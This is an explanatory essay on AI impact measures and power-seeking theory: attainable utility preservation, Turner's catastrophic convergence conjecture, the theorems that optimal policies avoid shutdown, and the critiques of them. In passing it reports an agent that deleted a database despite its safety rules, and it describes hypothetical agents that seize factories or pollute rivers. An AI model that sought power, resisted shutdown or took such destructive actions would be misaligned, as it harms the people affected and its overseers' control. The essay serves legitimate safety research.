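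*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of agents' actions, leaves the choice of comparison to a contract. The contract lists the external things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and specifies what counts as doing nothing in each situation. The agent's operator can't change that default after seeing the charge, because otherwise they would pick whichever default made the action look cheapest. The parties might agree on "send no money" for an agent that pays invoices, but if the agent runs a power grid, they would still have to decide what the grid does while the agent is idle.

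## Whether the agent's viewpoint can stand in for the human one

Designers who agree on a baseline must still decide whose prospects to compare with it. People care about changes in what they can achieve, but the best-developed measures track what the agent can achieve. When the robot blocks the canal, its attainable utility stays at 5 while the boat owner's falls from 10 to 2. Auxiliary goals help only if some happen to need an open canal.

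On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why anyone would measure the robot's loss when the owner's loss is the one that matters. Turner replied that convenience is a big part of it, because what a human can do is hard to quantify. Turner also gave a better reason, which is that people's loss is limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. For example, if the robot could reopen the canal in a day and the boat owner can tell it to, the owner loses about a day's trade, even if no human could clear the canal by hand.

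This only works if the robot accepts the correction, and Turner agreed with Filan that attainable utility preservation (AUP) implicitly relies on that. The robot must also be able to achieve the goal on the person's behalf. Turner's counterexample is a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner, an ability that doesn't help the owner. And the boat owner may have no authority over the robot.

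### Power as a warning sign

A stronger argument for the substitution doesn't assume that the robot is obedient. Most goals depend on the same few things, such as money, energy, land and freedom of movement. An agent that harms people badly is usually taking these things for itself, so the harm should show up as a gain in its own power.

Turner illustrates this with a settlement. You build it, then I take it over, fortify it and hire guards to keep you out. I can now farm the land, trade its goods or give it back to you, while you can do very little with it. We can measure this large gain in my abilities without knowing what you wanted the land for. If I had been penalized for that gain, I might have left you alone.

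*Reframing Impact* therefore proposes an agent that is rewarded for its task but penalized for any change in its power, in the everyday sense of the word. Such an agent could make paperclips by slightly improving an existing process, and would have little reason to build lots of factories or copy itself.

The proposal rests on what Turner calls the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. It holds that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe, in Turner's sense, destroys someone's ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if every policy that stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future does what people want. The conjecture follows from two sub-claims:

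- As long as humanity still has control over the future, its long-term attainable utility is reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened.
- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

Turner defends the first by arguing that human prospects are less fragile than human values. An agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe would lose everything the first time someone tied one. People, by contrast, can usually build something good after a setback if they have enough energy, time and competence.

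The conjecture allows for exceptions. Some unaligned goals are harmless, such as one for which the best policy is to do nothing. An "evil" goal of hurting people is catastrophic, but not because of power-seeking. Catastrophes can also be accidental, as in Turner's example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. The conjecture also covers only a single capable AI, not the wider consequences of many people deploying similar agents.

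### Oxygen on the moon

Even if the conjecture is true, an agent without power-seeking incentives might still be unsafe. One reader of the series compared the conjecture to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen. That is true, but people with oxygen would still tend to die there, since the moon also has no air pressure or food. The reader suggested a stronger wording, that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason.

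The stronger wording still describes the agent before anyone adds a penalty. The penalty changes which plan is best, and the new best plan may be harmful in another way. In this invented example, a factory agent chooses among three plans.

| Plan | Task reward | Gain in the agent's power | Loss to people | Score with a penalty weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize every factory in the country | 100 | 90 | 90 | −80 |
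| Run the machines faster and dump the waste in the river | 20 | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| Tune the machines | 12 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Without a penalty, the agent seizes the factories to gain power, as the conjecture predicts. Adding the penalty leads it to poison the river by dumping waste instead. Starting with a heavy penalty and gradually lowering it, as Turner also suggests, would rule out the seizure. But no penalty weight would make the agent prefer tuning the machines to dumping waste, because the penalty is the same for both plans.

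Turner could reply that the people by the river are still in control, so they can stop the agent and clean up. This reply repeats the first sub-claim, which most of the safety argument depends on. The claim is plausible for a polluted river, but less so for an engineered disease or anything else that people can't reverse in time.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner had begun studying power formally to find out why AUP's random goals protected anything people cared about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the power of a state s is

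POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best discounted reward available from s, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states, its POWER is 9/10.

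The main theorems count goals instead of averaging them. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, the best policy avoids shutdown. With a thousand final states, "off" gets the highest reward in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, and in this sense the best policy for "most" goals keeps options open.

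More power isn't always better, though. On AXRP, Turner imagines someone with a teleporter that can reach anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade would slightly increase their power, but for almost any destination, it would be quicker to go straight there than to upgrade first.

The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, an agent that plans perfectly, and an environment with the right symmetries. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes one extension to broader classes of decision-makers and another, which relies on simplifying assumptions, to trained agents that aren't perfectly optimal.

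The agent's viewpoint can stand in for the human one only if an agent's own power rises when it badly harms people. The theorems show that many goals lead agents to gain power, but they don't yet show this link to harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but admit that they don't formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

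### When one party's power costs another's

In a 2021 project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos proved a partial result about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' combined power is at least that total, and equals it exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, those opportunities disappear, and any power one player gains must come from the other.

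People and robots are rarely such complete opponents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an example at the other extreme, in which a group of friends order a pizza and are all so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer.

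Edouard Harris used simulations to measure what happens between these extremes. A "human" agent first learned to pursue its goals in a grid of nine squares, and then an AI learned to pursue its own goals while the human's behavior stayed fixed. When the two always had the same goals, the positions that gave one more power also gave the other more. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their power was about −0.5, even though they could stand on the same square and so couldn't block each other. In a larger world, the conflict was stronger when they couldn't share a square.

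These results support a penalty on the AI's power, because the positions it would discourage are on average bad for the human. But a correlation of −0.5 means that, even in a world of nine squares, the AI's power accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the human's. Designers who measured only the AI's power would miss much of that variation.

A gain in power can also be harmless. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* argues that if an AI has a credible route to independence in space, cooperating with people on Earth may be its fastest way to become more capable. A penalty on gaining power would discourage that cooperation as well as a takeover.

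### How much the theorems say about real agents

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from these theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many agents will pursue power, and the third is that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were a way to get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad finds that the theorems mostly concern agents avoiding shutdown.

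Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems show that most goals favour going there, and the danger has an easy fix. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

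A related objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how likely it was to have different ones. Say someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to have become a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

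This last objection seems right to me as a point about probability, but Thorstad's evidence that training will produce good values is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its output rejected the idea for sensible moral reasons.

The PocketOS agent also had safety rules in its instructions, and it deleted the database anyway.

Other philosophers accept part of the argument for power-seeking. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping their current desires. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their rivals, perhaps because they care at least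 a little about their rivals' people. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim that rational agents protect their own goals.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. One of the proofs, which matters directly for impact measures, shows that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

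| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are good) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 11% | 25% |

Neither option gives more power in general, so AUP will measure a larger gain from A if the designer fills its list with easy goals, and from B if the goals are demanding. This ambiguity mostly disappears near absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost anything is better placed to achieve almost every goal. The designer's choice of goals therefore affects a penalty on power least for a takeover and most for everyday work.

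Thorstad's criticism weakens the forecast of catastrophe more than it weakens the case for the penalty. If few agents would ever seek dangerous amounts of power, the penalty guards against something unlikely, but it could still work when needed. That depends on whether serious harm to people raises the agent's own power, which Thorstad's arguments don't settle.

### Harms that leave the agent's abilities unchanged

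Turner considers an event that traumatises all humans so badly that they can no longer get what they want, but leaves trout and AIs unaffected. Turner argues that this wouldn't show human values to be fragile, because the victims would have less power in general and so would also be worse at surviving or building red cubes. But an AI would have lost no power, so an impact measure based on its own abilities could stay at 0.

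Smaller harms can be just as invisible from the agent's viewpoint. An AI office assistant that emails someone's medical records to their employer can still send emails and edit files as well as before. The second sub-claim partly addresses this problem, since an agent rarely has a reason to cause such harm deliberately, but it doesn't cover carelessness.

The agent and the people around it also differ in what they can do, what they know and where they are. The care robot that put the medicine on the top shelf had a longer arm than the resident, who couldn't reach it. An agent that renames every file in an office and remembers the new names can still find files that the staff can't. A robot that locks a door and holds the only key can still open it, even though a person on the other side is shut in. In each case, the impact measured from the agent's viewpoint would be a good guide to the impact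 on people only if they could rely on the agent to fetch, search or unlock for them.

A measure tied to one agent can also miss abilities that other systems hold.

The grid-world tests mostly avoided these differences. No one can retrieve a crate wedged in a corner, so the agent's loss was a good indicator of the designer's. In other settings, designers could try to account for the differences by adding auxiliary goals that depend on the resident's reach or the staff's knowledge, but that would again require them to describe people.

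### Turner's credences and later doubts

When Turner finished *Reframing Impact* in 2020, the last post listed how likely each of its main claims was to be true. These are some of them:

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility describes how people feel impact | 95% |
| Penalising power, in the everyday sense, prevents catastrophe if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
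| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than humans | 65% |
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

Multiplying 85 per cent by 70 per cent gives about a 60 per cent chance that the conjecture is true and the idea works. Turner was therefore much more confident in the idea than in anyone being able to write it as a simple formula. These numbers are one person's judgement.

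By the 2021 AXRP interview, Turner had become less hopeful about using impact measures to restrain very powerful AI. Even if designers could limit how much impact an AI had, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little further, and one would probably go too far. An impact penalty also doesn't guarantee that training produces an agent with the intended goal. Turner leaned towards thinking that designers couldn't cleanly stop an agent from taking power by giving it a utility function to maximise.

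Turner later withdrew the more basic assumption that reward functions specify an agent's goals. Notes now at the top of several posts describe it as a misconception. On Turner's newer view, a reward mostly determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the agent has just done. An agent trained with a reward for making paperclips may end up wanting something else, or may have no goal that definite.

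The conjecture describes the best policies for a reward function, but a trained agent may not be trying to maximise reward at all, which weakens the conjecture as a prediction. For the same reason, subtracting impact from the reward during training discourages some behaviour but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that aims to have little impact.

The SafeLife results don't depend on the old assumption, because the researchers measured how many green patterns the trained agents destroyed, whatever the agents' goals were. Overman and Bayati's system depends on it even less, since it applies the penalty each time it chooses among proposed actions. But under both the old view of reward and the new one, the boat owner's loss is missing from the robot's figures, even if the robot follows the formula perfectly.

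## Whether impact can be defined without human values

A robot couldn't count the boat owner's loss without knowing something about what boat owners want. In 2018, Turner hoped for an impact measure that didn't require this knowledge. Other researchers doubt that such a measure could be useful.

### Why leave values out

An impact penalty is partly a safeguard against mistaken values, so it shouldn't contain the same mistakes. Suppose value learning and the penalty each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 per cent of the time. But if the agent calculates the penalty from the same faulty model of human values, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of both failing could be close to 10 per cent. Turner accepted that a penalty might rely partly on a roughly correct model, but then any error in the model would carry over to the penalty.

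Turner's other reason was that building a robust measure based on human values would already amount to solving alignment. Turner noted that this assumes the measure shows which changes are good.

An impact measure can depend on human values without revealing what people want. It might record how much the boat owner cares about the canal, but not whether the owner wants it open or closed. Blocking the canal would then score the same as an improvement that mattered equally to the owner. An agent that minimised this score would leave the canal alone, but it couldn't use the score to work out how to help anyone.

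Turner's argument is stronger than this example suggests, because the exact sizes of impacts reveal a lot about what the owner wants. Suppose the canal can be open, half blocked or fully blocked, and the measure gives the exact difference in the owner's utility between any two of these states. The difference is 4 between open and half blocked, 4 between half and fully blocked, and 8 between open and fully blocked. Only two rankings fit these numbers, one with the open canal at the top and one with it at the bottom. Knowing that the owner prefers an open canal settles which ranking is right, so a perfect measure of this kind, together with one such fact, completely describes what the owner wants.

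An impact penalty needs much less information about human values, because it only has to give each outcome's distance from a single baseline. If the baseline is a half-blocked canal, the open and fully blocked canals both score 4, and the scores don't show whether either is an improvement. With twenty possible outcomes, there would be about a million ways to sort them into better and worse than the baseline. Designers could therefore know how much people care about each change without knowing much about what people want.

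### Toxic waste and a bucket of water

The argument against a value-neutral definition of impact is that the changes worth counting depend on what people care about. Naiff and Goel draw this conclusion from Armstrong's example of an AI that kills everyone to correct the planets' orbits.

Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn a reward of 100, but one releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 2 tonnes of poison. With a penalty of λ per tonne, the oxygen reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the poisonous one scores 100 − 2λ. Raising λ never makes the AI choose the oxygen reaction, because it prefers the poisonous one at any λ above 0 and shuts the plant once λ passes 50. This kind of penalty would also discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if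 it found a free way to do it.

Nobody proposes mass as a serious measure of impact. On AXRP, Krakovna described a harder case, which came from Armstrong. A robot walking past a swimming pool might knock a bucket of water into it. The spill matters only if the water in the bucket is special in some way, even though spilling special water and spilling ordinary water could be nearly identical physically. Krakovna wasn't sure about the example but agreed with its conclusion.

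Armstrong makes the general argument in *How much can value learning be disentangled*. For any AI that does something useful and has a low impact by human standards, someone could write down a utility function that ranks the useful act as the worst thing the AI could have done. So no action has a low impact for every possible party, and designers have to decide which parties count.

Turner objected that the same reasoning would show that no AI can be friendly, because whatever a friendly AI does is bad according to some utility function. In Turner's view, an AI only has to be friendly to us, and likewise it only needs to have a low impact on the great majority of reasonable utility functions. Armstrong answered that, in practice, designers need human values to decide which functions are reasonable. Turner thought that a very broad set would do, including goals as simple as staying switched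 on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible.

Turner's proposal is neutral in the sense that nobody has to describe human values to write down a goal about blue pixels. Whether it protects people depends on whether actions that badly harm them also change how well an agent could pursue almost any goal, which is a factual question. Armstrong conceded that the case against neutrality rested more on experience with failed proposals than on a full formal argument.

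### Neutral, safe and useful

In 2019, Turner asked users of the forum LessWrong for their *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One answer quotes Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who thinks it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and let an AI do useful things. A measure can easily meet any two of these conditions. A flat penalty on everything except doing nothing, which Shah had raised against Turner's 2018 list, is independent of human values and prevents catastrophes, but it stops the AI from doing anything useful. Having no penalty is also independent of human values and lets the AI be useful, but it doesn't prevent catastrophes. A perfect description of human values would prevent catastrophes and let the AI be useful, but it wouldn't be independent of those values.

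Shah offers this as a likely trade-off and not as a theorem. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. A neutral measure scores actions without any information about what people care about.
2. Some useful actions differ from some catastrophes mainly in how much people mind them.
3. A neutral measure will therefore give the useful action and the catastrophe similar scores.
4. A limit strict enough to prevent the catastrophe will also prevent the useful action.

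It follows that a neutral measure can prevent every catastrophe only by ruling out a lot of useful work.

Shah supported premise 2 with the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A neutral measure would have to give it the same score in that world as in ours.

Turner disputed this premise, and said that nobody had described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. A program that wins at Go leaves people able to beat it later, even if only by switching it off. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, while ordinary work doesn't, so a neutral measure could distinguish the two. Another commenter replied that an AI could cause extreme suffering to a simulated victim without changing much about what anyone else can do. Turner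 agreed that this would be very bad and that impact measures do nothing to prevent it, but considered it a separate problem.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a less exotic counterexample in which AI makes the world change faster and faster, people understand less and less of it, and they come to depend on AI so much that they can no longer choose their direction. He asked in what sense this has a higher objective impact than what people want from AI, such as help in negotiating agreements and improving institutions. Turner answered that a good measure would limit how much each agent could change the world, and that several agents together would have no more impact than the sum of their limits. Such limits would slow the change, but a million small changes in the same direction could still add up to a large one.

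Turner also replied that human values can affect a neutral measure through the off-switch. People switch off agents that do things they hate, and AUP heavily penalizes actions likely to get the agent switched off. The agent has to predict how people will react, but designers don't have to tell it what people value.

Shah liked this idea but thought it captured only part of what people want. For example, it gives an AI no way to stop an approaching asteroid, even if the AI knows that people would want it to. If the effect were strong enough to be the main reason AUP works, Shah would call AUP a way of learning values. The idea also works only for harms that people notice while they can still reach the switch.

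Turner and Shah did not persuade each other. Turner pointed out that earlier claims about what impact measures could never do had proved wrong. Shah replied that failing to think of a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the claim covers every possible goal.

### Learning impact from people

Krakovna agrees with Shah, and said on the AXRP podcast that a measure probably can't be both neutral and useful. But Krakovna doesn't consider neutrality very important. In the LessWrong discussion, Krakovna suggested asking instead whether an impact measure is easier to design than an AI that learns human values in general.

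Shah helped develop a method that may pass this test. It infers what people care about from the state of the world when the AI arrives. Lindner and colleagues explain that it assumes people have already arranged things to suit themselves. For instance, an intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been careful to walk around it. The method doesn't require asking people what they care about, but it presumably reveals little about harms they have never had to avoid.

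Naiff and Goel argue in more detail that it is easier to learn what people find impactful than what they value. One reason is that many errors do little damage. If an agent may take only actions with an impact below 2, it will avoid flooding a house whether it scores the flood at 8 or 80. If it overestimates the impact of watering a plant, it becomes less useful. For an agent that maximises human values, errors in either direction are unsafe, since it may pursue whatever it overestimates.

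The dangerous error is for the learned measure to score a disaster below 2. Suppose a thousand harmful plans would each earn more than any harmless one, and the measure catches 99 per cent of them. It misses ten, and a capable agent will choose one of those. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit mistakes in the measure, and want researchers to study how often this happens.

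They also think that designers can use stand-ins for what people care about, such as the moon. They require that a stand-in change significantly only when something people care about does too. This prevents false alarms, but safety requires that whenever something people care about changes significantly, at least one stand-in does too. The moon alone fails this test, because an AI could kill everyone without moving the moon. Designers would need enough stand-ins to cover every serious harm, which is the same problem Armstrong and Levinstein faced with their billions of variables.

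Naiff and Goel suggest building a learned measure by training a separate classifier on people's ratings of how impactful various actions are. They would do this after the model has learned how the world works, so that later learning doesn't distort its concept of impact. Overman and Bayati's system has a similar structure, with separate overseers scoring the actions the main agent proposes.

Naiff and Goel argue that a separate impact score is useful even if designers are already learning from people and could teach the AI their values instead, because the AI's estimates of value will often be uncertain. Suppose an AI thinks that someone might commit a crime, and estimates that restraining them would do slightly more good than harm. Restraining a person is a drastic step, and a small error in the estimate could mean that it does more harm than good. With a separate impact score, the AI would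 leave the person alone, much as an investor might turn down a risky investment with a slightly positive expected return.

Krakovna suggests a separate impact term because people could inspect it more easily, even if the AI learned it from human preferences. Developers could look up the impact score for deleting a customer's database, for example. A single score for overall value would mix that harm with the benefit of finishing the task. Krakovna was not very certain that this advantage justifies a separate term.

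### Do people agree about impact?

Naiff and Goel's remaining reason is that people agree more about impact than about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that the invasion of Poland had a large impact, but disagreed about whether it was good. Researchers could test this by asking the same people how big a deal various actions are and how good they are, then comparing how much the answers to each question vary.

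In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people on whether they would tolerate minor side effects and whether they would rearrange their surroundings to prevent them. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them, all over 30, to the main surveys. They analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

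About 77 per cent of participants would tolerate a household robot with side effects such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. 88 per cent would tolerate a car that gave a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate one that braked hard at stop signs. As a group, people were less tolerant of the more severe side effect.

Individuals differed a lot, however. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average tolerance score was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. The reported confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.35 and 1.14. If everyone had picked a number at random, the standard deviation would have been 1.41, so the scores for the robot were nearly as spread out as random ones.

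This is only weak evidence against Naiff and Goel, because tolerance isn't the same as impact. Two people might agree that a wet wall is trivial, but one might be less patient about it. People who tolerated a side effect could also still care about it. About 74 per cent of participants were willing to put up a protective sheet to limit the robot's side effects, so at least half of them must have been willing both to tolerate the problem and to act on it. The survey also covered only mild side effects and asked people to judge them as users and passengers, so a pedestrian or a neighbour might have answered differently.

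*From Interaction to Impact*, the 2024 study of phone apps, doesn't settle the question either, because it compared language models with a classification that experts developed. The claim about Gandhi and Hitler remains plausible, but this evidence doesn't test it because the same people didn't rate both impact and value.

### Other reasons for pessimism

Turner had started the LessWrong discussion in response to Oliver Habryka. As Turner recounts in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, but had recommended a grant for Turner's research anyway, partly because other researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about the work.

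Several respondents doubted that impact measures make alignment easier. One expected them to be part of implementing a solution, but didn't think that working on them separately brought the solution closer. Filan pointed out that any computer doing important work alters the weather by giving off heat, and changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. To ignore the changes that don't matter, a measure would need to describe the world much as humans do. Filan suspected that anyone who could provide such a description could instead teach the AI human values directly. This was more an impression than a firm belief, and it may underestimate how much less information is needed to measure distance from one baseline.

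The researcher Wei Dai raised a problem with aiming only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that avoids only catastrophes may still cause many smaller harms. People couldn't safely use it for ordinary purposes, such as inventing a better widget, and would have to save it for work important enough to justify those harms, such as reducing the risk of human extinction.

Krakovna worried about butterfly effects, the large and unpredictable consequences of small actions. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed ignoring them when measuring impact, but an agent might then cause them deliberately to get what it wants without a penalty. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions, but this would also make the agent less useful.

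One reason Turner listed was that a clean measure might exist only for very powerful agents. A weaker agent might miss large effects because it can't predict them as well as a person could. Turner also noted that even if the problem of measuring impact were completely solved, people might still not know how to reach a good future.

Krakovna worried most that things people don't care about would dominate a neutral measure. Random auxiliary goals, for example, might mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that AUP's goals can depend on what the agent observes instead of the full state of the world. If someone paints part of a wall, an agent that dislikes the colour can look elsewhere and lose very little.

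Krakovna thought the best way to find out was to test impact measures in bigger worlds, such as Atari games. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments the following year were a step in that direction. Their penalty worked even near the random spawners, which counts against Krakovna's concern. However, a real room contains far more irrelevant detail than a SafeLife level.
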